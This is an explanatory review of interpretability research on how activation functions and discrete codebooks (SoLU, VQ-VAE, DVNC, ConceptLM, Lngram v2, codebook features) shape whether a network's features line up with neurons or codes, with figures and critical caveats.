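Bird tested this on autoencoders, networks trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. In the main experiments, the autoencoders compressed colour images from the CIFAR dataset, each made up of 3,072 numbers, into vectors of 18 to 32 numbers. He avoided classifiers because an output with one neuron per class has privileged axes of its own. He also started from random weights with no preferred direction. For each setting, he trained five networks with each version of tanh for 125 passes through the data.

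In most of the experiments, Bird examined the compressed vector before it reached any activation function, so the function could affect the vector only through training. Training adjusts weights according to how a small change in each activation would alter the error, and the slope of the activation function scales that signal. At (2, 0.5), the slope of tanh is 0.07 for the first neuron and 0.79 for the second, so the same error signal moves the second neuron about 11 times as far. Isotropic tanh also scales the signal unevenly, damping changes in length more than changes in direction, but it does so identically whichever way the vector points. Bird suggests that the direction-dependent scaling of ordinary tanh gradually gathers vectors into certain regions, though he does not derive where the clusters should form.

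### Beams and rings

Nobody can plot an 18-dimensional vector directly, so Bird devised the Privileged-Plane Projective method. It uses the plane defined by each pair of neuron axes, which gives 153 planes for 18 neurons. For each plane, it keeps the vectors that have at least 75% of their length in that plane and plots them as points. It then overlays all the planes in one picture, where bright spots mark directions and lengths that many vectors share.

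With elementwise tanh, the vectors gathered into narrow beams, some along the axes and some along the diagonals between them, and the beams sharpened during training. With isotropic tanh, the vectors mostly formed smooth rings. Some of the deeper isotropic networks developed clusters, but with no consistent relation to the axes. Bird attributes these clusters to the images or the task. Widening the layer from 18 to 32 neurons made the elementwise beams more concentrated, while the isotropic vectors spread more thinly through the larger space. Autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed much the same contrast.

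Beams are discrete in direction, but the vectors within each beam still vary continuously in length, so the networks' representations are not limited to a finite set of states. Bird suggests that a vector's direction might represent the meaning and its length the degree, which would suit a feature such as brightness better than an on-or-off code.

The pictures show more clearly that the two functions differ than by how much. In trained elementwise networks, about 200,000 points passed the 75% threshold, compared with about 2,000 in isotropic ones, and Bird concludes that the great majority of vectors lay in the beams. But a vector close to one axis passes the threshold in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so about 12,000 of his 60,000 images could account for all 200,000 points.

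Overlaying the planes also hides how many beams there are. A single cluster along the fifth neuron would appear as a vertical beam in the planes that pair it with neurons 1 to 4, and as a horizontal beam in the planes that pair it with neurons 6 to 18. Some elementwise networks produced almost empty pictures, which Bird attributes to clusters along diagonals that involve many neurons. He may be right, but the pictures can't confirm it because the method discards such diagonals. A vector spread equally over all 18 neurons, for example, has only 33% of its length in any one plane.

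Bird checked the method for false patterns. When he ran it on random vectors with no preferred direction, faint clusters still appeared along the axes, because the method counts vectors near an axis repeatedly. Raw pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, produced false diagonal clusters even before training, and standardising the pixels largely removed them. Neither effect is strong enough to explain the narrow beams, and both would affect the two activation functions equally. However, he judged the plots by eye and left a numerical measure of clustering to future work.

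### Does the symmetry matter, or the shape of the curve?

Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU to check whether the result depended on some peculiarity of tanh, such as the way it levels off for large inputs. Leaky-ReLU never levels off. It leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Bird's isotropic version keeps a vector's direction but shrinks any vector shorter than 1 to a hundredth of its length and subtracts 0.99 from the length of every longer one. Again the elementwise networks developed beams and the isotropic ones stayed mostly smooth.

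With Leaky-ReLU, the beams at the first compressed layer instead usually lay along a single diagonal, where two neurons are both positive or both negative. Bird connects this to the function's narrower symmetry, since it treats positive and negative values differently. It leaves a vector unchanged only if every neuron is positive, which is one of the 262,144 possible sign combinations for 18 neurons. He proposes that training stretches the data across the border of this region, where the function's effect changes. However, his method discards vectors that spread equally over all 18 neurons, so the visible beams must consist of vectors dominated by two neurons and may be only the edge of a larger cluster.

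A further test separated the effect of the activation function's symmetry from that of its shape. Bird built two variants of Leaky-ReLU that treat positive and negative values alike, as tanh does. Their beams tended to lie along the axes, as they had with tanh in many networks, although the match was closer for one variant. This is the best evidence in the study that the function's symmetry helps determine where clusters form.

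### What the clusters cost

Bird also compared how well the networks reconstructed images that were not in their training data. On standardised CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had lower error than elementwise tanh at every width and depth he tried. On MNIST it did better in every setting except the deepest and widest, where elementwise tanh did slightly better. Isotropic Leaky-ReLU had the lowest error in all its comparisons. Results for tanh on raw CIFAR images were mixed, and in one setting elementwise tanh beat every alternative. Bird describes the margins as slight or large but gives no percentages, and he calls the results preliminary.

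Bird suggests that the clusters cause the extra error, because vectors concentrated in a few directions can preserve fewer differences between images. That is plausible, but changing the activation function also changed the computation in every later layer, so the elementwise networks might have done worse even without clusters. Reconstructing an image depends on keeping detail, whereas a classifier can discard most of it, and Bird expects clustering to do less harm in classification.

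### Is the readable structure an artefact?

Based on these experiments, Bird suggests that the neurons with clear meanings, features along separate directions and features in superposition that researchers have found may all depend on the common choice of elementwise activation functions. If he is right, some of the structure that makes networks interpretable comes from the activation function and would disappear with a different one.

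Bird's earlier paper, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), gives this some support. It used activation functions whose special directions he could rotate away from the neurons. The clusters followed the rotated directions, so something other than the data determined where they lay. Many of the clusters also corresponded to a recognisable meaning.

Explaining a feature's position does not explain its existence, however. In the first compressed layer of Bird's autoencoders, each neuron's value is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. Such a transformation can stretch and turn a cloud of data points, but it cannot turn a round cloud into a star with several arms. If that layer really contains several beams, the images must already have been unevenly spread in a way that the encoder could pick out. The activation function would explain why training chose that view of the images and aligned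 it with the neurons, but it would not have created the differences between the images.

Elhage and colleagues expect the pressure toward superposition to be stronger where there is no privileged basis, but Bird's networks suggest that features settle into separate, overlapping directions only when the activation function is elementwise. Both can be true if elementwise functions elsewhere in a network shape vectors that have no privileged basis themselves. The toy models fit this reading, since they stop superposing features when the elementwise ReLU at the output is removed.

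A label on a neuron may describe a boundary partly created by the activation function. Researchers could check this by retraining the network with a different function and looking for the same feature in any direction. A designer could also choose a function that produces more clustering where people need to inspect a model. Bird warns that somebody who wanted to make a model hard to audit could instead choose isotropic functions, because many interpretability tools rely on separate clusters.

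Isotropic networks may still be open to a different kind of analysis. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses the fact that we can rotate an isotropic layer freely if we adjust its neighbours to match. Singular value decomposition splits a layer's table of weights into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. The neighbouring layers can absorb both rotations, which leaves only the stretches. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others then needs only 100 weights instead of 10,000, and the network's outputs do not change. Treating every other layer this way removes about half the weights of a deep network. The connections become much simpler to follow, but the procedure does not give the units a meaning. To find meaningful units, Bird suggests choosing the rotation by independent component analysis, which looks for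 statistically independent directions in the activations.

These results don't show how strong the effect is in a language model. Bird's layers had at most 32 neurons, whereas each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072. A transformer also has attention, normalization layers and connections that skip layers, which could strengthen or cancel the bias. Its output has special axes too, one per token in the vocabulary, and Bird deliberately kept such axes out of his experiments. He considers transformers the hardest architecture to make predictions about and proposes adding their components one at a time.

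### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had already tried changing the activation function in language models three years earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to make features line up with the neurons in MLP layers, the main part of a transformer that has a privileged basis. They replaced the usual GELU function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

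Softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax output. A neuron with a large value therefore suppresses the others in its layer, as these examples with four neurons show.

| Input | SoLU output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
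| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two inputs both have length 4, but SoLU keeps 95% of that length when the input is concentrated on one neuron and 25% when it is spread over four. This encourages a network to give a feature its own neuron when a strong signal from that feature is useful. SoLU therefore favours alignment with neurons and approximately sparse activations, but its outputs still vary continuously and are not discrete.

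A model with SoLU alone performed about as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap grew with model size. Few companies would accept that loss in a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Elhage and colleagues removed the gap by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, an operation that shifts and rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread. Across models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, those with SoLU and LayerNorm matched ordinary models that were between 5% smaller and 5% larger. They did somewhat better on arithmetic and somewhat worse on trivia questions, and training slowed by less than 1%.

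To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one to two minutes to look for a theme. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each model's ordinary counterpart.

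The usual summary of the result, a rise in the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%, covers only the models with 1 to 40 layers. With 240 neurons in each group, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models might represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but also allow that SoLU may work less well at that scale.

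Part of the gain came from the extra LayerNorm. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the full SoLU version.

SoLU helped the researchers find things they had missed. They had made little progress on the first MLP layer of any model despite considerable effort, but they quickly understood many early neurons in SoLU models. Three of these each responded to the word "die" in one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), but not in English. A neuron in a later layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. In the last layer, a neuron responded to the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, which helped the model spell "stragglers". The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions of most neurons were still quick impressions.

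### How information got through in small activations

The LayerNorm that restored performance also let the network get around the restriction. Suppose two inputs to a SoLU layer are (4, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU turns them into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the same two neurons are strongly active in the first case and weakly active in the second. LayerNorm rescales both outputs to (1, 1, −1, −1). The rest of the network therefore receives the same signal in both cases, and a feature spread over several weakly active neurons can have as much effect as a strong one.

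LayerNorm cancels the division in softmax, because dividing every value in a layer by the same number changes only the scale. The model's outputs would be identical if its activation function were x · exp(x). The exponential widens the gap between large and small values, so the function still favours a few strong neurons. But the raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where the division made spread-out patterns look fainter without reducing their effect on the model's outputs.

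Elhage and colleagues looked for signs that features were passing through in this way by comparing the passages that activated a neuron at different strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. One researcher sorted around a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. After the LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word. The sorting was not blinded and covered only one neuron, but the researchers formed the same impression from a variety of others.

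"Softmax Linear Units" concludes that SoLU may create two tiers of features. Those in the upper tier line up with neurons and dominate the activations when present, while those in the lower tier spread over many neurons and matter mostly when no dominant feature is active. SoLU makes the upper-tier features easier to find, but it may make the lower-tier features, which are a form of leakage, harder to study than in an ordinary model. It could also give researchers the false impression that they had found every feature.

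The researchers also see evidence for superposition in these results, since performance fell when SoLU discouraged it and recovered when LayerNorm allowed it again. They call this evidence circumstantial because LayerNorm also makes networks easier to train, which is why they originally added it. They attribute only part of the recovery to superposition.

### What became of the approach

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their ratings. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have the same meaning when less active. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations, such as SoLU models. The rise to 60% therefore overstates how much of these networks people could interpret.

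Anthropic researchers later turned to extracting features from a model after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a one-layer transformer and obtained many interpretable features. They also examined the full range of activation strengths, which addressed the weakness in the SoLU ratings. The method leaves the original model unchanged, so it does not reduce the model's performance. Its features need not line up with neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe typical features of this kind as combinations of extremely many neurons, which they say makes it hard to trace how an MLP computes them.

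That difficulty is one reason to want features to align with individual neurons, and the 2026 audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues have revived this idea for models with no special activation function. If their results hold up, the 35% interpretability rate that raters gave ordinary neurons in 2022 may have been due as much to the two-minute limit as to the neurons.

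## Discrete messages between parts of a network

Changing a network's activation function can make its activations cluster along certain directions, but the activations still vary continuously. Vector quantization makes them discrete by replacing each vector with the nearest code in a finite codebook. Each replacement loses some information, so designers often quantize only the messages between parts of the network, or add codes alongside a continuous state.

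### Choosing the nearest code

Suppose part of a network outputs the vector (0.8, 0.3) and the codebook contains four codes.

| Code | Position | Distance from (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.36 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.06 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 1.82 |
| D | (0, −1) | 1.53 |

Code A is the nearest, so the next part of the network receives (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.3). The quantization error is the difference between these two vectors, (0.2, −0.3), which has length 0.36. The vector (0.9, −0.1) would also become (1, 0), so later parts of the network could not distinguish it from (0.8, 0.3).

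Vector quantization is an old compression technique. Its use inside neural networks owes much to the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. The VQ-VAE is an autoencoder whose decoder receives only discrete codes. It stored a 128 by 128 pixel image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each chosen from 512, which takes about 43 times fewer bits than the original. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier. On a set of smaller images, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value, compared with 4.51 for a similar model with continuous vectors.

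Van den Oord and colleagues also checked what the codes meant. They trained a VQ-VAE on recorded speech without transcripts and matched each of its 128 codes to the phoneme (speech sound) that most often accompanied it. These matches gave the correct phoneme 49.3% of the time, versus 7.2% for random codes. The codes clearly track phonemes, but a transcript made from these labels would be wrong about half the time. The researchers note that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it, which a fixed list of labels cannot capture.

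### Training through a hard choice

Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a value changed slightly. If the vector in the example moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.3), the quantizer still outputs A, so the gradient is zero. On the border between A and B, the output jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the gradient is undefined. The gradient therefore can't be used to adjust the encoder, the part of the network that produced the vector.

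The straight-through estimator gets round this by skipping the quantizer when the gradient travels back. The decoder still receives code A, and the gradient calculated at A passes unchanged to the encoder. Suppose the loss would fall if the decoder's input had a smaller first number and a larger second one. The estimator applies that correction to the encoder's vector, which might move from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.6). The new vector is closer to B than to A, so the network uses B the next time it gets the same input.

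*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed it for neurons that are either on or off. The paper calls the estimator clearly biased. The estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons, but may not when it passes through several layers. In vector quantization, the bias arises because the gradient is calculated at the quantized vector, such as (1, 0), but applied at the original vector, such as (0.8, 0.3). A larger quantization error therefore tends to make the estimate worse.

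The estimator bypasses the codes, so they need their own training signal. The VQ-VAE adds two terms to the loss, both based on the squared distance between the vector and its code (0.13 in the example). One moves the code toward the vector, and the other, weighted by 0.25, moves the vector toward the code. This second term prevents the encoder's outputs from growing faster than the codes can adjust.

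### Unused codes and codebook collapse

Only the chosen code gets an update, so a code that falls out of use can stay out of use. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) traces such dead codes to changes in the encoder during training. Suppose the encoder produces vectors near (1, 0) for some inputs, which get code A, and near (−1, 0) for others, which get code C. If all its outputs then shift by 2 along the first axis, the two groups end up near (3, 0) and (1, 0), and A is the nearest code for both. Training moves A toward their average, (2, 0), and leaves C at (−1, 0). The quantizer will not choose C again unless the encoder drifts back. A real update shifts the outputs much less than this, but the shifts accumulate over training.

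Codebook collapse occurs when only a small fraction of the codes remain in use. *NSVQ* (2026) describes how collapse can reinforce itself. With fewer active codes, the average quantization error grows, which makes the straight-through gradient less accurate and causes the encoder to drift further. According to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026), the problem can be especially severe in large codebooks. Two common remedies, listed in *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023), are to replace unused codes with randomly sampled vectors and to keep some randomness in the choice of code during training.

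Collapse hurts interpretability as well as performance. If a network uses only 200 of 10,000 codes, there are fewer codes to label, but each covers a wider mix of inputs and is less likely to have a single meaning.

### Continuous modules with a shared codebook

*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) applied vector quantization to networks with separate components. The method, DVNC, leaves each component's internal state continuous and quantizes only what it receives from the others. Human language inspired this approach, since two people with quite different ideas of a cat can still communicate using the shared word.

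One code per message would be very coarse, so DVNC splits each message into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest code from a shared codebook of L codes. With the four codes above, the message (0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.9, 0.2, −1.1) splits into three pairs, which become A, B and D, so the receiving component gets (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1). Three segments with four options each allow 4³ = 64 different messages, and G segments with L options each allow L^G.

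The paper illustrates this with the sentence "John owns a car", for which it gives G = 15 and L = 30, or about 1.4 × 10^22 possible messages. These figures fit 15 characters from an alphabet of about 30. If that is the intended reading, the example also shows why the codes may be hard to interpret. A single segment of a message might mean nothing by itself, like the letter "a" in "car".

Liu and colleagues tested DVNC in three architectures. In a graph neural network, which represents objects as nodes and their relations as edges, they quantized the combined message that reaches each node. In a modular recurrent network, they quantized the output of the attention step through which the modules exchange information. In both networks, everything a component receives from the others is quantized. In a transformer, they quantized the attention output only in the last two layers, so earlier layers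 could still pass continuous information between positions.

### The theoretical case for discrete messages

Quantization removes noise that is too small to change the nearest code. In the example, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.1) arrive as the same message. But near the border between two codes, quantization magnifies small differences, since (0.51, 0.49) becomes A and (0.49, 0.51) becomes B.

Liu and colleagues make the argument formal by bounding the gap between a network's average result on n examples and its expected result on new ones. They do this separately for the inputs that produce each possible message. If no result exceeds α in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap for every message is at most:

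α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

For continuous messages of m numbers, they divide the space of messages into small regions and bound the gap for each region by:

α √((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ςR/√n

Here R is the maximum length of a message, and ς reflects how sharply the result can change when the message changes slightly. This last term, which represents sensitivity to noise, disappears with quantization.

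With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the figures for "John owns a car", the first bound is about 0.05α. For continuous messages of 100,000 numbers, the paper's example size, the second bound is at least 7.7α, which is larger than any possible gap and so guarantees nothing.

The comparison is less decisive than it appears from these numbers. The upper bound for continuous messages is loose, so it does not show that they generalise badly. Both bounds also assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new inputs, and the first treats the codebook as fixed in advance. When Liu and colleagues allow for a learned encoder and codebook, the number of possible messages, L^G, replaces G ln L. With 10^22 messages, this bound is useless for any real dataset, although the continuous version is typically worse.

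### Results in and out of distribution

The transformer experiment used pictures of coloured shapes and questions about one, two or three objects. The paper describes no shift between the training and test pictures for this task.

| Model | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 97.8% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| DVNC, 1 segment | 98.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| DVNC, 8 segments | 98.8% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
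| DVNC, 16 segments | 98.0% | 84.0% | 61.3% |

Accuracy rose mainly on questions about several objects, as one would expect if the codes improved communication between positions.

Most of the other experiments tested networks out of distribution, on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. The graph networks learned to predict movement in scenes with five objects and were then tested on scenes with three or two. Another task used balls of different sizes in the test. The modular network learned to add a sequence of numbers followed by meaningless filler, and the test changed the amount of filler. DVNC improved performance in all of these tasks. It helped only moderately when the modular network had to recognise handwritten digits at unfamiliar resolutions.

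The researchers also predicted movement in eight Atari games, starting from different points in the game than in training. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong and from 0.20 to 0.29 in Alien. The paper claims statistically significant gains in six games and marginal ones in the other two. But only five of its reported p-values meet the usual 5% threshold, and the result for Boxing (p = 0.69) is no evidence of a gain.

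Liu and colleagues chose tasks where communication matters and where its content can be described in discrete terms, so the results don't show how DVNC performs elsewhere. The benefit also depended on what they quantized. On the adding task, quantizing the modules' inputs or internal updates helped, but much less than quantizing their messages. In the graph networks, quantizing individual edges instead of the combined message gave significantly worse and very erratic results.

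All of this evidence concerns generalisation. The researchers did not label the codes or ask anyone to predict a network's behaviour from its messages, so the results do not show whether people can understand the codes. Later reinforcement learning experiments suggest that the gains may come from the sparse binary form of the codes rather than from discreteness itself.

### Predicting four tokens at a time

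Some recent language models add codes to an otherwise ordinary network. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which predicts upcoming text in groups of four tokens as well as one token at a time. It averages the continuous states of four consecutive tokens into one vector, which the paper calls a concept. A concept may not correspond to a single idea, because a new group starts after every fourth token, even in the middle of a phrase.

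ConceptLM splits each concept vector into segments and gives every segment its own codebook of 64 codes. Twelve segments allow 64^12, or about 5 × 10^21, different concepts. Two additional layers predict the next concept from the earlier ones, and the model adds this prediction to the continuous states of the tokens.

ConceptLM's prediction is continuous because the model mixes all 64 codes for each segment, using predicted weights, instead of choosing one. For example, mixing the earlier codes A and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give (0.6, 0.4), which is not in the codebook. The training loss also compares the prediction with the continuous concept vector rather than with that vector's nearest code.

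In early experiments, the codebooks often collapsed. Liu and colleagues prevented this by passing all the codes through a small shared network, which kept nearly 100% of them in use. Because the codes share that network's weights, an update for one code also moves the others, including unused ones.

The table shows average perplexity on four text datasets, where lower is better. The "extra layers" models have two added ordinary layers to match ConceptLM's size. ContextLM is an earlier model that also works with groups of tokens but has no codebook, so it is the best comparison for judging what the codes add.

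| Model size | Ordinary GPT-2 | Extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 101.9 | 99.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 |
| 355 million | 52.6 | 52.6 | 43.1 | 40.5 |
| 774 million | 36.4 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 29.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.7 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 26.4 |

ContextLM achieves most of the improvement over ordinary GPT-2 without any codes. At the largest size, its average is slightly better than ConceptLM's, although ConceptLM does better on three of the four datasets. Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger existing model, averaged 47.6 across four benchmarks with ConceptLM's method added, compared with 47.5 after equal training without the additions and 47.2 with two extra ordinary layers. The codes therefore neither harmed nor helped performance much. The paper does not test whether people can interpret them.

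### Discrete addresses for a memory

Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram v2*, examined what their codes represent. Lngram v2 adds a memory to two layers of a model that handles text and images. The version they analysed has 128 parallel routes per layer. For each token, every route calculates four numbers from the continuous state and keeps only whether each one is positive. For example, (0.7, −0.2, 1.3, −0.5) becomes 1010, one of 16 possible codes. The route combines the current token's code with those of the one or two tokens before it and uses the result as an address in a table of learned vectors. The model then uses attention to select from the retrieved vectors and adds the result to its continuous state.

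The straight-through estimator fails in this design. In a VQ-VAE, the chosen code is close to the vector it replaces, so a correction for one usually works for the other. In Lngram v2, flipping one bit leads to a different table entry, which may be unrelated. Zheng and colleagues instead look up the entry that flipping the bit would retrieve and use the difference between the two entries to estimate whether the flip would reduce the loss. In a controlled comparison, this method gave a validation loss of 2.86, compared with 7.33 for the straight-through estimator.

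To measure how much information the codes preserve, the researchers used 7,000 reference images and 3,000 new ones. For each query from a new image, they found the 10 reference images whose codes matched on the most routes and used these to predict which objects and other concepts were present. They made the same predictions from the continuous states and from a baseline that used only information such as the image's source and the token's position.

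In one test at layer 1, the task was to identify what a small region of the image contained. Average precision was 0.470 with continuous states, 0.397 with codes and 0.008 with the baseline, so the codes kept 84% of the continuous states' gain over the baseline (0.389 of 0.462). Across three such tests, the codes kept 82% to 84% of the gain at layer 1 and 66% to 74% at layer 13.

These percentages are relative to what this matching method can extract from the continuous states, and a better method might extract more. Training may also account for only part of the information kept. The signs of random weighted sums roughly preserve which vectors are similar, so an untrained set of routes might have kept much of it too.

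Individual codes are much less informative. Of the 14,002 links between a code and a concept that the researchers could test on new images, about 66% held up. Even in one of the clearest examples, the chance that a giraffe was present rose only from 2.4% to 21.7% when a particular code appeared. The representation is distributed across the routes, even though every value is discrete. Using all 128 routes gave at least twice the average precision of the best single route, and in one test 12 times as much.

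The codes can also change during training. In a model that was still learning to combine separately trained text and image components, 77% of image codes at layer 13 stayed the same from one saved version to the next, compared with 92% in a more mature model. So a label that fits a code at one point in training might not fit it later. The instability also made the memory less useful, and Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend adding it only after the model's representations have settled.

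In the mature 2-billion-parameter model, Lngram v2 raised the average benchmark score from 47.25 to 47.93, with a gain in all three training runs. Another kind of lookup memory scored 47.24. An ordinary sparse layer with almost the same number of added parameters scored 45.86, below the model with no additions, so it was a weak baseline. At 30 billion parameters, Lngram v2 raised the score from 78.23 to 79.71, but the matched comparisons were not repeated at that size.

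### What the continuous path carries

ConceptLM and Lngram v2 can use discrete codes with little harm to performance because they add the codes to the continuous state instead of replacing it. Suppose the state is (0.8, 0.3) and code A contributes (1, 0). The sum is (1.8, 0.3), so later layers still receive the 0.3, which would be lost if the network passed on only the code. If the codes don't help, training can shrink their contribution and leave the model working much as it would without them. Lngram v2 has a built-in way to do this, since its attention step can give most of its weight to an entry that contributes nothing.

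For the same reason, the codes are an incomplete record of what the model computes. Code A contains no information about the 0.3, which can still affect the output. This is a particularly direct form of leakage, because the architecture provides a separate route for information the codes leave out.

Zheng and colleagues switched off the memory at both layers to measure how much their model depended on it. The most likely next token changed for only 6 of 48 documents. At layer 13, the memory altered the continuous state by about 6% of its length for image tokens and 0.6% for text tokens. Even a perfect explanation of the codes would therefore leave out most of what determined the model's top prediction for the other 42 documents.

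The benchmark scores of such models also don't measure how much strict discreteness would reduce performance, because later layers still have access to the information that quantization discards. The VQ-VAE gives a fairer measure, since its decoder received only codes, and it needed about 4% more bits on small images. For language models, a stricter test is to quantize activations at every layer, as Tamkin and colleagues did.

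## Codebooks at every layer of a language model

ConceptLM and Lngram v2 add codes to a continuous state. Tamkin and colleagues instead replaced the outputs of a model's components with codes at every layer, a method they call codebook features. Their paper, which appeared in 2023 and at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, is the most direct test of the argument for building discreteness into models, because it reports both what the codes reveal and the drawbacks of using them.

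### Replacing an activation with codes

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP reads this vector and adds its output to it. Tamkin and colleagues apply codebooks to these outputs before they are added to the stream. Some of their models have a codebook for each attention head, some have one for each MLP, and some have both. The stream has no codebook because deep networks are hard to train without an uninterrupted running sum.

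A codebook compares the component's output with every code by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The codebook picks the k most similar codes and passes on their sum. For example, if the output is (0.8, 0.3) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the similarities are 0.94, 0.35, −0.94 and −0.35. With k = 1, the stream receives (1, 0). With k = 2, it receives (1, 1), which is further from the original output because each code is added at full strength however weakly it matches. Training therefore has to find codes whose sums are useful. An output of (8, 3) would produce the same result as (0.8, 0.3), since both point the same way.

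Tamkin and colleagues added the codebooks to trained models and continued training them with two equally weighted losses. The first was the usual next-token prediction loss, whose gradients reached the rest of the network through the straight-through estimator. The second was the mean squared difference between a codebook's input and its output. Without it, the codes tended to grow longer during training, because their length doesn't affect which ones the codebook picks. The second loss updated only the codes, because letting it also change the component's output would have harmed the model's abilities.

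This makes the channel very narrow. Selecting one of 10,000 codes conveys at most log₂(10,000) bits (about 13.3), whereas 128 activations carry 512 bits even at a coarse 4 bits each. Selecting eight of the codes conveys up to 91 bits, and selecting 100 conveys up to 804.

### A machine with 100 states

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes match real categories by using data whose categories they knew. They generated the data with a finite state machine, a model that is in one of a fixed number of states at each step. It had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each could lead to any of 10 randomly chosen states with equal probability. They trained a small four-layer transformer to continue the sequences. The transformer received the states as single digits, so 18, 00 and 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and it had to learn both where each state began and which states could follow it.

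The version they analysed had codebooks with k = 1 at every attention head and every MLP. In the last three MLP layers, many codes responded to the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in one layer responded to the 0 in state 40. Other codes responded to one of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit following it. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, enough for one per state but not one per combination, so the codes separated information that the neurons could only hold in overlapping form.

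In this network, the codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best neurons. A single neuron is a fairly weak baseline, though. The comparison did not include directions across many neurons, which might have detected the states as well as the codes did.

Tamkin and colleagues then swapped codes to test whether the network used them. They replaced the code for the current state with the code for a different one and measured how closely the predicted next digit matched what should follow the new state. Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to the one expected for the new state. Swapping the codes for a state plus a digit made the two almost identical. Both changes matched the codes' labels. Swapping codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect, so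 editing the state reliably required changing codes in several MLP layers at once.

Some attention heads, however, had codes for all states that start with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these codes might help a later layer identify the full state, or might be left over from earlier in training. Other codes had no discernible pattern.

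Codes also became less specific deeper in the network. In early layers, nearly every code stood for a single state or combination, but in later layers several often shared one code. Those sharing a code had much more similar next-digit probabilities than random pairs. The network apparently shifts from identifying the current state to preparing its prediction, so it no longer needs to distinguish states that are likely to be followed by the same digits. A person who labelled these late codes by the states that activate them would get a list that looks arbitrary, much like a polysemantic neuron's, unless they also checked what tends to follow those states.

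### The price of one code at a time

The readable network was also much worse at the task. The table shows how often each version moved to a state that the machine allows. Random guessing would do so about 10% of the time.

| Codebooks | Codes per codebook | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only, k = 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
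| Heads and MLPs, k = 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLPs, k = 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLPs, k = 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and MLPs, k = 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy greatly understates the damage. The machine's choices are random, so no network could predict them much better than 46% of the time. The k = 1 version lost only about one point of accuracy, but its share of valid transitions fell by a third.

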